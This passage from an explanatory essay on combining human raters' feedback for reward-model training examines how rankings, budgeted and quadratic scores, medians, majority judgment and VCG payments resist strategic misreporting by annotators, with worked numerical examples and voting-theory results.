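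Majority labels stop the burying in the earlier examples. When two of the five raters move A below C, A still beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it stays first. In the 20-rater example, the single burial changes one vote in each of seven lopsided contests but doesn't change who wins any of them. An answer that beats every other answer by majority always comes first under this rule.

Burying still works when it can reverse a majority. Suppose two raters rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by three votes to two and C by four to one. If the two supporters of B bury A by ranking it last, C beats A by three votes to two. The majorities now form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer has one win, so all three get the same reward.

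If the trained model then gives all three equally often, the two raters have replaced A with an even mixture of A, B and C. They gain if they value A less than the average of B and C. Under the Borda count, burying A in the same way would have made B win outright, by 6 points to A's 5. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more ranked options sometimes rewards misreporting.

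Majority labels also omit the size of the majority, so the reward model gets the same label for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority. Near-duplicates also remain a problem, because adding a slightly worse copy of B gives one more win to B and to every answer that beats both.

Xiao and colleagues point out that when only one person judges each pair, that person's choice is the majority, so ordinary training already follows the Copeland rule. They regard this as a lucky result of limited annotation budgets. But using one rater per pair doesn't protect against strategic raters, because a single false answer decides the pair.

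### Marking the large gaps

A ranking can convey more about intensity if raters can mark where quality drops sharply. Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, give the example of a vegetarian choosing between four restaurants. She ranks them b, d, c, a and marks the gap between d and c, because only b and d have good vegetarian food. In their model, a mark means that the lower option is worth at most a fraction α of the one above it, so if α is one half, the upper option is at least twice as good.

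This example shows how much a rule can lose by using only rankings and ignoring how much raters value each answer. Suppose there are 100 answers and ten equal groups of raters, each ranking a different answer first. Each rater's utilities add up to 1. One group values only its first choice, and everyone else values all 100 answers equally. Choosing that group's first choice gives an average utility of 0.109, and any other answer gives 0.009. The rankings don't reveal which group has the strong preference, and choosing at random among the ten first choices gives an average of 0.019.

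If the group that cares marks every gap and the others mark none, a rule that uses the marks can find the right answer. When α is one half, Kahng and colleagues' argument guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible utility for any preferences that fit these marked rankings. The advantage over rules that ignore marks can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

Strategic raters would remove much of this advantage. If a group can make its favourite more likely to win by marking every gap, every group has a reason to do so, and the rule is back to guessing among ten. Kahng and colleagues also consider requiring raters to mark every large gap, but a developer can't see raters' utilities and so can't check whether they comply. The researchers leave strategyproof rules to future work.

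Kahng and colleagues mention a modified Borda count in which the vegetarian's restaurants might get 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0 points. The marked gap, between the second and third restaurants, is four times as large as the others, but the total range is still 3. Because the range is fixed, marking every gap would bring back the ordinary Borda points, so a strategic rater has to choose where to put the mark.

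With three answers and a range of 2, the same idea makes a marked gap worth 1.6 points and an unmarked gap worth 0.4. Suppose the five raters from the first burying example all think A and B are good and C is terrible. Honest raters would mark the gap above C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mark the gap above C | 9.2 | 8.8 | 0 |
| B's two supporters mark the gap between B and A | 6.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
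| All five mark the gap below their favourite | 6.8 | 5.2 | 0 |

The two supporters of B can now make B win without misreporting their order. Burying A would take only another 0.4 points per rater from A, compared with a full point in the ordinary Borda count. When all five raters exaggerate, A wins and C still has no points, whereas mutual burying gave C 5 points out of 15. The mark therefore gives raters a less harmful way to exaggerate, although it no longer shows that everyone considers C far worse than the other two.

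## Budgeted scores: points, votes and money

A fixed budget discourages exaggeration because a rater who overstates the importance of one issue has less left for the others. Whether this makes honest reporting the best choice depends on how the amount of budget needed rises with the influence a rater wants.

### One rater, three budgets

Suppose a rater has views on three issues: how a chatbot answers medical questions, how it tells jokes, and how it formats lists. They care three times as much about the first as about each of the others, so their stakes are 3, 1 and 1. Suppose also that each extra point has the same small chance, p, of changing the outcome on any issue. If the rater reports v₁, v₂ and v₃, their expected gain is

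expected gain = p × (3v₁ + v₂ + v₃)

| Rule | Best report |
|---|---|
| Free ratings from 0 to 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Linear budget: v points cost v, with 99 to spend | 99, 0, 0 |
| Quadratic budget: v votes cost v² credits, with 99 to spend | 9, 3, 3 |

With free ratings, every extra point adds to the gain, so the rater gives each issue the maximum.

The linear budget is known as cumulative voting. Each point adds 3p to the gain if the rater puts it on the first issue and p if they put it on another. Moving a point to the first issue therefore always gains 2p, so the rater puts all 99 points there. This gives a gain of 297p, compared with 217.8p for dividing the points honestly as 59.4, 19.8 and 19.8. The rater's allocation shows which issue they care about most, but not by how much.

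Under the quadratic budget, the rater maximises the same gain subject to v₁² + v₂² + v₃² = 99. The standard method is to subtract a multiple λ of the cost from the gain and set each derivative to zero:

3p = 2λv₁, p = 2λv₂, p = 2λv₃

The first vote count must therefore be three times each of the others. Substituting this into the budget gives 9v₂² + v₂² + v₂² = 99, so v₂ = 3 and the best report is 9, 3, 3, with a gain of 33p. Spending every credit on the first issue would buy 9.95 votes, for a gain of 29.8p, and splitting the credits equally among the issues would give 28.7p.

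When v votes cost v², the price of one more vote rises in proportion to the votes already bought. Only the square leads the rater to buy three times as many votes on the first issue as on each of the others, which is the true ratio. If v votes cost v³, the rater would buy only 1.7 times as many, and if they cost v^1.5, nine times as many.

*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proposed the rule for yes-or-no decisions, with voters paying real money. Later versions replaced the money with equal budgets of credits. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally models the credit version for choices among several options.

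### When some votes matter more than others

The result of 9, 3, 3 assumes that a vote is equally likely to change the outcome on each of the three issues. If the chances differ, the best number of votes on each issue is proportional to the stake multiplied by that chance.

| Relative chance of changing each outcome | Best report with 99 credits |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 9, 3, 3 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 5.7, 5.7, 5.7 |
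| 1, 6, 6 | 3.3, 6.6, 6.6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 7.0, 7.0 |

In the third row, the rater seems to care twice as much about jokes as about medical questions, although their real stakes are the other way round. In the last row, they seem not to care about medical questions at all.

In language model training, the same number of points can also have more effect on some behaviours than on others. If the model gives one of two answers with probability q, a small increase in that answer's reward changes its behaviour in proportion to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.05 when q is 95%. A strategic rater would therefore put few points on a behaviour the model already gets right, however important, and more on one that is still undecided. They would also put more points on common prompts than on rare ones.

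This may do little harm if a developer only needs to know which side wins on each issue. When everyone agrees that an issue is nearly settled, both sides buy fewer votes and the same side will usually win. But a reward model learns from the size of the votes, so it would treat the issue as unimportant. And if raters disagree about how close the result will be, the side that expects a closer result buys more votes.

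In a large group, each person's chance of changing the outcome may be too small to motivate anyone. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically*, argue that people then vote for other reasons, which may also affect how many votes they buy. Raters who mainly want to express their views might ignore their chance of changing the outcome and report their stakes fairly accurately, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

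Budgets can also make raters misreport the order of several answers to one prompt. The earlier rater values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0. If only A and B can win, the rater does best with 100 credits by casting 7.1 votes for A, 7.1 against B and none on C. This puts C ahead of B, although the rater considers C the worst answer. If only B and C can win, the rater votes for B, against C and not at all on A, which puts B ahead of A, their favourite. The rater had no reason to reverse any pair under free ratings.

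### Equal budgets don't show who cares more

A rater with stakes of 30, 10 and 10 would also report 9, 3 and 3, and so would one with stakes of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Budgeted scores measure how much a rater cares about each issue relative to the others, but not how much the rater cares overall.

It can still help a minority with strong views, as long as the majority has something else to spend its credits on. In the earlier example of 100 users, 20 find answer A extremely useful (a utility gap of 1) and 80 slightly prefer B (a gap of 0.1). If that is the only prompt, everyone spends all their credits on it. If each user has 100 credits, B wins by 800 votes to 200, just as it would win a simple majority vote.

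The users now also vote on a second prompt, on which the 80 have a gap of 1 and the 20 have a gap of 0.1. If both prompts are equally open, each user casts 9.95 votes on the prompt they care about and about 1 on the other. A then wins the first prompt by 199 votes to 80, which is the better outcome because A has the higher average utility. The developer still hasn't measured how strongly anyone feels overall. The method works here because the two groups feel equally strongly about different prompts.

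This also creates a problem for annotation, where a rater may judge thousands of answers but can budget only over a small batch at a time. Suppose one batch of ten pairs contains one dangerous mistake and nine trivial differences, while another contains ten dangerous mistakes. With 100 credits per batch, an honest rater casts almost 10 votes on the mistake in the first batch, but only 3.2 on each mistake in the second. A reward model trained on these numbers would learn that equally dangerous mistakes differ threefold in importance. The developer could estimate how much a vote is worth in each batch by including the same reference pair in all of them.

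### Trading votes and opening extra accounts

Quadratic prices give raters a reason to cooperate, because the first few votes on any issue cost the fewest credits. Suppose one rater cares only about medical questions and another only about jokes. With 100 credits, each can buy 10 votes on their own issue. If each instead spends 50 credits on each issue, they buy 7.1 votes on each, and each issue gets 14.1 votes in total. Both raters gain 41% more influence over the issue they care about, at the expense of everyone else.

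The raters don't need such different interests. Georgescu and colleagues give an example with two voters and three options:

| | Votes before | Cost | Votes after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 6, 5, −4 | 77 | 7, 4, −3 | 74 |
| Voter B | 10, 1, −1 | 102 | 9, 2, −2 | 89 |

Each option gets the same combined votes as before, but the pair has saved 16 credits, which they could spend on more votes. Georgescu and colleagues argue that people's preferences differ enough to make such trades possible in almost any real election.

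Their main defence is secrecy. In the first example, a rater who breaks the agreement gets 7.1 votes from their partner and adds 10 of their own, so each has a reason to cheat if neither can prove how they voted. They also cite Weyl's analysis, which found that a colluding group has to be large relative to the electorate to spoil the result. That offers less protection in annotation, where a handful of people may judge each prompt. Secrecy can also conflict with other obligations. According to Gitcoin's *Quadratic voting*, Democrats in the Colorado House used anonymous quadratic ballots to rank spending bills until a court ruled in January 2024 that anonymous voting conflicted with the state's open-meetings law.

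Extra accounts are a problem for every format, but they are worse under quadratic voting. Someone who registers four times gets four budgets and four times the influence. Even if the developer could hold the total to 100 credits, four accounts with 25 credits each could buy 5 votes apiece, for a total of 20, while a single account with all 100 credits could buy only 10. Splitting a linear budget gains nothing. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) suggests replacing the formula that adds up the votes with a crowdfunding platform's formula that takes connections between contributors into account.

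Near-duplicate answers can also split an honest group's votes. Suppose four raters each spend all 100 of their credits on A and three spend all theirs on B, so A wins by 40 votes to 30. If the list also contains a copy of A and A's supporters divide their credits equally between the two, each gets 28.3 votes and B wins. Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a copy doesn't change the winner, but they assume the copy gets as many votes as the original while all other votes stay the same. Raters who have already spent their whole budget can't vote that way.

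### Standardising scores imposes a budget

A developer can impose a quadratic budget without telling raters about it. The usual way to standardise a rater's scores is to subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The squares of a rater's standardised scores always add up to n, the number of scores. Someone who rates three answers therefore has 3 credits to spend, whatever numbers they write. For scores of 10, 6 and 0, the standardised scores are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30, and their squares add up to 3.

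As shown earlier, this rater can still gain by moving B to one end of the scale if one particular race is close. The table shows the rater's relative gain from four possible reports. Each gain is the standardised gap between a pair of answers times the rater's utility gap for that pair, summed over the races that might be close.

| Scores for A, B, C | All three races equally likely | Only A against B is close |
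|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (honest) | 37.0 | 3.9 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 33.9 | 0.0 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 29.7 | 8.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 14.7 | 9.8 |

Honest scores are best if every race is equally likely, just as under a quadratic budget. If only A and B are in contention, the best report puts C above B. Standardisation therefore protects against raters who exaggerate everything, but not against raters who know which options are in contention.

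This equivalence still holds on a bounded scale if raters can use fractions and see all the answers before scoring. They can then fit any pattern into the range, since standardisation gives 5, 3, 0 the same result as 10, 6, 0. The equivalence fails on a coarse scale. Suppose one of ten answers is worth 100 to a rater and the other nine are worth between 0 and 4. On a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, the honest scores for those nine would lie between 1 and 1.16, so they would all round to 1. The equivalence also fails when raters see answers one at a time, because a rater who has already given a good answer 10 out of 10 can't give a later, better answer a higher score.

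Standardisation differs from an explicit budget in two other ways. Raters with a budget can leave credits unused if they care little about anything in the batch, whereas standardised scores always use the full amount. Subtracting the mean also removes a rater's general level of support. Scores of 3, 1, 1 become identical to scores of 1, −1, −1, even though the second rater opposes two of the proposals. Removing this information is reasonable for rival answers to one prompt, but not for separate issues.

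Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing prices by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean, which may not impose a budget. Their raters stated only positive amounts, and a rater who named nearly the same price every time could gain far more influence because the standard deviation would be tiny. Prices of 3, 1 and 1 become 3.2, 1.1 and 1.1 after division, but prices of 3, 2.9 and 2.9 become 63.6, 61.5 and 61.5. Dividing by the square root of the average squared price would prevent this.

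### Bonus votes and quotas

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler budget called storable votes. Voters face several yes-or-no decisions and can cast extra votes on one by giving up votes on others. The version recommended for large elections gives everyone one ordinary vote per decision and one bonus vote to use on any of them. The rater with stakes of 3, 1 and 1 would cast 2, 1 and 1 if the issues were equally open.

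A bonus vote records less information than a quadratic budget, but it is much easier to explain and limits how far anyone can exaggerate. Even if everyone in a minority uses the bonus vote and nobody in the majority does, the minority needs more than a third of the voters to win. For example, if all 20 of A's enthusiasts use their bonus vote and none of B's 80 supporters do, A still loses by 80 votes to 40. The equivalent in annotation would be to let each rater mark one comparison in every batch to count double.

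Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein developed a more general approach, which links many similar decisions by limiting how often a person may give each report. Suppose a developer knows that raters consider the chosen answer "much better" in 20% of pairs, "better" in 30% and "slightly better" in 50%. In a batch of ten pairs, each rater must use "much better" exactly twice, "better" three times and "slightly better" five times. If the outcome is equally uncertain for every pair, a strategic rater does best by using "much better" for the two pairs they care about most, which is what the developer wants.

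An honest rater may not be able to comply. If five of the ten pairs contain serious mistakes, three of them will get a label that is too weak. This happens less in larger batches because the true share of "much better" pairs varies less, typically by about 13 percentage points in random batches of ten but only 1.3 in batches of 1,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that with enough linked decisions, people have little reason to misreport, and the outcome comes close to what full honesty would achieve.

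The theorem assumes that the designer knows how common each preference is and that preferences are independent across decisions. As with any equal budget, a rater who feels more strongly than most people can't show it. A quota is even stricter than standardisation because it fixes how often each label appears, not only the sum of squares.

### Surveys that make people choose

Researchers have tested quadratic budgets mainly in opinion surveys. Respondents usually couldn't influence a policy by exaggerating, so the results show whether budgets measure intensity better than ratings do, not whether they deter strategic raters. But people may overstate their views for other reasons, such as party loyalty, and under a budget, overstating one view also leaves them fewer points for other issues.

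Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked registered voters in the United States about ten policies, including gun background checks, abortion and the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a 7-point Likert scale, 1,048 to a quadratic survey with 100 credits, and 1,055 to both in turn. Likert answers often clustered at the ends of the scale, while the quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve. Some of that moderation is unavoidable, since ten votes on one issue use all 100 credits.

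The more useful test was whether votes predicted interest in taking action. After the survey, respondents could ask for information on how to influence each policy. People who chose the highest Likert category asked 42.3% of the time, and those who cast three or more votes in favour asked 42.8% of the time. But within the second group, people who had cast more votes were more likely to ask, so the budget separated people whom the Likert scale put in a single category. Asking takes very little effort, though, and a rating scale with more levels might have separated some of them as well.

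*I can show what I really like* (2021) reports a stronger test, in two randomised experiments on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Each participant entered a lottery for $35 and said how much of any winnings they would donate to each option they had judged, according to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), the researchers' summary. In one experiment, the options were social causes. Quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than Likert ratings did, especially when participants had a medium or large budget.

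A third experiment tested which part of the method was responsible. Neither a linear budget nor quadratic prices without a budget performed significantly better than a Likert scale. This fits the theory, which requires both quadratic prices and a budget. However, Crowd Dynamics Lab calls the results preliminary, and the lack of a significant difference from Likert doesn't prove that these versions were worse than the full method.

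The largest comparison is *Who cares* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), which randomly assigned a representative sample of 3,551 Americans to one of three surveys on ten policies. The first used 7-category Likert questions. The second, a simpler alternative to quadratic voting, added a question about how important each issue was to the respondent, and the researchers multiplied the two answers. The third gave respondents 100 credits for quadratic votes. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 prize to donate to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

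Quadratic votes predicted donations better than Likert answers did. Moving from one end of the scale to the other went with a change in donations to gun groups that was 0.59 standard deviations larger for quadratic votes than for Likert answers. On the later tasks, the quadratic survey's effects were at least twice as large as the Likert survey's, while adding the importance question to the Likert survey raised its effects by at most half. The samples for these tasks were smaller, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the quadratic survey and the importance question worked equally well.

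Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself. Many respondents chose the highest Likert category, but very few cast seven votes on one issue, which the researchers treated as the top of the quadratic scale. People at the two ends of the quadratic scale are therefore rarer and more committed than those at the ends of the Likert scale. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise rose along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

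### The burden on respondents

Quadratic surveys take more effort. Respondents in the study by Quarfoot and colleagues spent an average of 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 on the Likert scale, and first watched a 90-second explanation. They revised 35% of their answers, compared with 8%. The researchers interpret the extra effort as careful thought, but some of it was probably arithmetic. Completion rates were similar, at 65% and 68%, and respondents rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Likert. In the later study by Cavaillé and colleagues, 6% of respondents dropped out of the quadratic survey and 1% out of the others.

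Leftover credits can also lead people to record preferences they don't have. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue. They suspect that some respondents used up their last credits by buying single votes on issues they had meant to leave neutral. A reward model would learn a small preference from such a vote even if the rater had none.

It isn't clear how the burden grows with the number of items. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 40 people quadratic surveys with either 6 or 24 options. Half used an ordinary interface, and the rest first sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups. Participants then rated their mental workload from 0 to 100.

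| | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | 43.2 | 34.6 |
| Sorting first | 35.4 | 42.0 |

Workload may have been lower for the long list on the ordinary interface because people took shortcuts. But each group had only ten members, their scores varied widely, and the differences were not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues did find that people who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. Points ballots are demanding even without quadratic prices. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) found that they were among the slowest formats for voters to complete.

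### Making raters pay

Real money is the strictest budget, because a rater can spend it on things that have nothing to do with the survey. Suppose v votes cost c × v² dollars and a rater would pay u dollars to get their way. They maximise p × u × v − c × v², so their best choice is

v = p × u / (2c)

When people buy votes with money, someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many, which doesn't happen with equal budgets of credits. If everyone faces the same chance p, each side's total votes are proportional to the total value it has at stake, so the side with more at stake wins. Lalley and Weyl base their claim that the rule is efficient in large populations on this result. The rule treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which gives rich people more influence than poor people who feel just as strongly.

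The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges people for the harm their report does to others. Suppose Ana would pay $6 for a chatbot to use answer A, while Ben and Carla would pay $2 and $3 for B. A wins by $6 to $5. Without Ana, B would have won, which is worth $5 to the other two, so she pays $5 and is $1 better off. Claiming $100 wouldn't change the result or her payment. If A were worth only $4 to her, claiming more than $5 would make A win but leave her $1 worse off. She therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the others report.

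People often find it easier to compare options than to put a price on them. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026), a planner asks each person to make pairwise comparisons, fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers, and uses the models to choose an outcome and calculate VCG payments. The payments remove nearly all the benefit of exaggerating by choosing too consistently.

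The protection is only approximate, because the planner estimates preferences from limited data. With high probability, a person's gain is limited to an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons each person makes. Quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves this limit. The proof assumes that costs are linear in known features and that the planner knows how noisy people's choices are. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market that pays households to shift their energy use. They did not apply it to language models.

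Using VCG in RLHF would be difficult. To calculate one rater's payment, a developer has to know which model it would have trained without that rater's data. That could mean retraining for every rater or relying on an approximation. Annotators also expect to receive money rather than pay it. And VCG is vulnerable to pairs of raters who cooperate. If Ana and a friend both claim that A is worth $100 to them, A would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays anything.

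### Budgeted scores in AI training

No developer appears to have published a reward model trained on budgeted scores. Whitfill and Slocum's dataset of prices comes closest. A caption in their paper says raters had a fixed budget across all prompts, but the instructions set no such limit, and the conclusion lists fixed budgets as future work. Their training method could use quadratic votes instead of prices by fitting each reward gap to the number of votes a rater cast.

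*VickreyFeedback* (2024) uses an auction to gather preference data more cheaply, then fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter language model on that data. The auction affects what a developer pays for feedback, but it doesn't make raters pay for more influence.

AI systems have used quadratic budgets to choose between finished answers. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), several language models propose answers and score one another's proposals. Each model has 100 points to give, and the system scales its scores down if they add up to more than that. The system then takes the square root of each score and divides it by 10, so a model that gives three proposals 81, 9 and 9 points contributes 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The system adds up each proposal's contributions to select an answer, and doesn't train a reward model on them.

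## Medians, and the limits of rules that make honesty pay

A budget discourages exaggeration because raters who inflate one answer's score have fewer points left for the others. A developer can also keep an ordinary rating scale and combine the scores by taking the median instead of the mean. Raters who want an answer's combined score to be close to their own view then can't gain by exaggerating. This protection weakens when raters care which answer wins, and theorems from voting theory limit how well any rule can do in that case.

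### Why honesty is the best report under a median

In the earlier example with ratings of 6, 6 and 3, the median stays at 6 whatever the third rater reports.

The general argument covers any odd number of raters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has an ideal score and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. If a rater's honest report is below the median, any other report below the median leaves it unchanged, and a report above it can only raise it, further from the rater's ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a rater whose ideal is above the median, and a rater whose ideal equals the median has nothing to gain by misreporting. None of this depends on whether the other raters are honest, so the rule is strategyproof.

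When the median is used, even a group of raters with single-peaked preferences can't misreport in a way that benefits all its members, according to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022). The survey adds that other fixed positions in the sorted list of ratings resist misreporting as well as the middle one. A developer who wants cautious scores could therefore use the third-lowest of eleven ratings and still give raters no reason to exaggerate.

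In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described every strategyproof rule of this kind that treats raters alike. As *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2024) restates the result, each such rule adds n + 1 fixed scores, called phantoms, to the scores from n raters and takes the median of them all. With five raters, three phantoms at 0 and three at 10 cancel out, leaving the ordinary median of the raters' scores.

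Phantoms at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 give a result closer to the mean. For raters with views of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the median of all eleven numbers is 5. Renault and Trannoy's strategic raters also produce a 5 when a developer averages their scores. Under the phantom rule the raters report honestly, so the developer can still see how much they disagree.

Evenly spaced phantoms also keep minorities from being ignored. If 20 of 100 raters want a score of 10 and 80 want 0, the ordinary median is 0, but the phantom rule gives 2, the same as the mean. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) proves that no other strategyproof rule is proportional in this way.

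A developer can train a reward model towards the median by using absolute error instead of squared error, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Nano. Under absolute error, every rating pulls the model's prediction with the same force, however far away it is. If the model predicts 6, a rating of 0 pulls no harder than a rating of 3.

### When raters care which answer wins

The proof assumes that each rater wants the score itself to be near their ideal, and Conitzer and colleagues attach the same condition to the median. This assumption makes sense when the score directly sets something, such as how readily a chatbot should refuse requests, but less sense when raters care mainly about which answer scores higher.

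Suppose five raters score two answers, A and B, and the answer with the higher median score wins. The fifth rater thinks A deserves an 8 and B deserves a 7.

| | Other four scores | Median if the fifth rater is honest | Median if the fifth rater gives B a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 7 | 5 |

Giving B a 0 moves its median away from the 7 that this rater thinks it deserves, but it also makes their favourite win.

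The fifth rater can move B's median only between 5 and 8, the two middle scores among the other four. In a large panel with many moderate scores, that range is usually tiny, but on a divisive prompt it can be the whole scale. If 50 raters give an answer 0 and 50 give it 10, one more rater can set the median anywhere from 0 to 10 but can move the mean by only a tenth of a point.

### Majority judgment

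Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, defend their median-based voting method. Voters grade every candidate in words, from "Outstanding" to "To Reject", and the candidate with the best median grade wins. Candidates often share a median grade, so a tie-break compares the shares of voters who graded each candidate above and below that median, and the largest share decides. In a poll before the 2012 French presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a median of "Good". The largest share was the 45% of voters who graded Hollande above "Good", so he finished ahead.

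Balinski and Laraki also analysed a figure skating competition with nine judges. If the organisers had added up the scores, any one judge could have produced their preferred order of finish by changing their scores. Under majority judgment, the judges had far fewer opportunities to do this.

Honesty is always best under majority judgment when two candidates are polarising, meaning that the higher a voter grades one, the lower they grade the other. Suppose five raters give A scores of 9, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and give B scores of 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, in the same order. B wins with a median of 6 to A's 4. The two raters who prefer A have already scored A above its median and B below its median, so more extreme scores would change neither median. Balinski and Laraki argue that voters are most tempted to exaggerate about such pairs. Two answers that take opposite sides of a political question might be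 polarising in this sense, but two good answers that most raters like are not, which is why the fifth rater in the earlier example could gain by exaggerating.

In *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (2018), the economist Jean-François Laslier, a critic of the method, uses an example from the mathematician Warren Smith. The example is loosely based on the 2000 US presidential election, with scores out of 20.

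| Voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Median | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Nader wins with only three first choices out of 100, because Gore's supporters gave Nader a 6. If three of them had given Nader a 0 instead, Nader's median would have dropped to 0 and Gore would have won. Gore's supporters therefore have a strong reason to exaggerate how much they dislike Nader.

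### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. Diving competitions with five judges drop the highest and lowest scores, and those with seven drop the two highest and two lowest. Balinski and Laraki see this as a step towards the median, which drops every score except the middle one.

Suppose four judges give a dive 4, 6, 7 and 8, and a fifth judge thinks it deserves a 5 and wants the result as close to 5 as possible.

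| Rule | Result if the fifth judge reports 5 | Fifth judge's best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 4 or lower | 5.67 |
| Median | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Under the trimmed mean, the fifth judge still gains by reporting a lower score, but gains nothing more by going below 4, the lowest of the other scores. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean uses more than one judge's score, so it keeps some information about how far apart the judges are.

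### What a median leaves out

A median resists exaggeration because moving a score further from the middle doesn't change it. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. In the earlier example of 20 enthusiasts for A and 80 users who slightly prefer B, the median utility is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so B wins despite its lower average. The result would be the same if the 20 enthusiasts valued A at 0.2 instead of 1.

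The median can even override strong preferences that almost everyone shares. In another of Laslier's examples, 50 voters give A 20 out of 20 and B 11, another 50 give A 9 and B 0, and one voter gives A 9 and B 10. B wins because its median is 10 and A's is 9. Yet 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by 9 points, and A's mean score is 14.4, compared with 5.5 for B.

Balinski and Laraki reply that majority judgment sometimes lets an intense minority defeat an indifferent majority. Suppose three raters slightly prefer B, giving A scores of 6, 4 and 3 and B scores of 7, 5 and 4. Two others give A a 9 and B a 0. A wins with a median of 6 to B's 4, but only because the majority is honest. If the three who prefer B give A a 0 and B a 10, B wins with a median of 10 to A's 0. With two answers, a majority can always win this way, so when raters are strategic, taking the median gives the same result as a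 majority vote.

Raters can also get a better result by not voting. Laslier describes nine friends choosing between two restaurants. The median grades are "Quite good" for A and "Acceptable" for B, so they choose A. Two latecomers then grade A "Excellent" and B "Very good". A's median stays the same, but B's rises to "Good", so B wins. Both latecomers prefer A and would have got it if they hadn't voted.

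### Why no rule is safe with three or more answers

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that the problem extends beyond medians. Suppose a rule picks a single winner without chance, at least three options can win, and raters can have any preferences. If no rater can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular rater always gets their favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that the theorem covers scores as well as rankings, so a developer can't avoid it by changing the format.

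The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, because a rater who prefers A can only help A by voting for it. It doesn't apply to the median either, if we assume limits on what raters want. That assumption is reasonable for a single score, but it seldom holds for preferences among several options. If voters could place candidates on a line and always preferred those closer to them, the candidates each voter approved of would be next to each other on it. With 16 candidates, that allows at most 137 different approval ballots. Balinski and Laraki report that 2,587 voters cast 813 different ones in an experiment during the 2002 French presidential election.

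The theorem shows that a profitable misreport exists in some situation, but not that raters will often find one. Conitzer and colleagues note that raters may have less reason to misreport if they don't know the other raters' preferences or the aggregation rule. They compare relying on this ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. An and Du warn that annotators can start answering strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

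### The cost of guaranteed honesty

Rules that use chance, such as a random dictatorship, can be strategyproof without giving one rater all the power. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen ask how much of the best possible total utility such rules can guarantee. They rescale each rater's utilities so that the favourite option is worth 1 and the least favourite 0. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, and it is also optimal on this scale because every rater has the same utility gap between the options. With three or more options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee 94% of the best total, whatever feedback format it uses.

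The proof uses three raters with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

A rule must choose A at least 54% of the time to deliver 94% of 2.3 on average. Rater 1 prefers B, so they get at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.

Now suppose rater 1 claims that A is worth almost nothing. The reported totals are about 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the rule must deliver at least 94% of 2, or 1.88. But rater 1 must not gain from the lie, so their real utility must stay at or below 0.838. If a, b and c are the chances of choosing each answer after the lie, then

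1.6a + 2b + c ≥ 1.88

0.7a + b ≤ 0.838

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.9a + b + c ≥ 1.042. This is impossible, because the three chances add up to 1.

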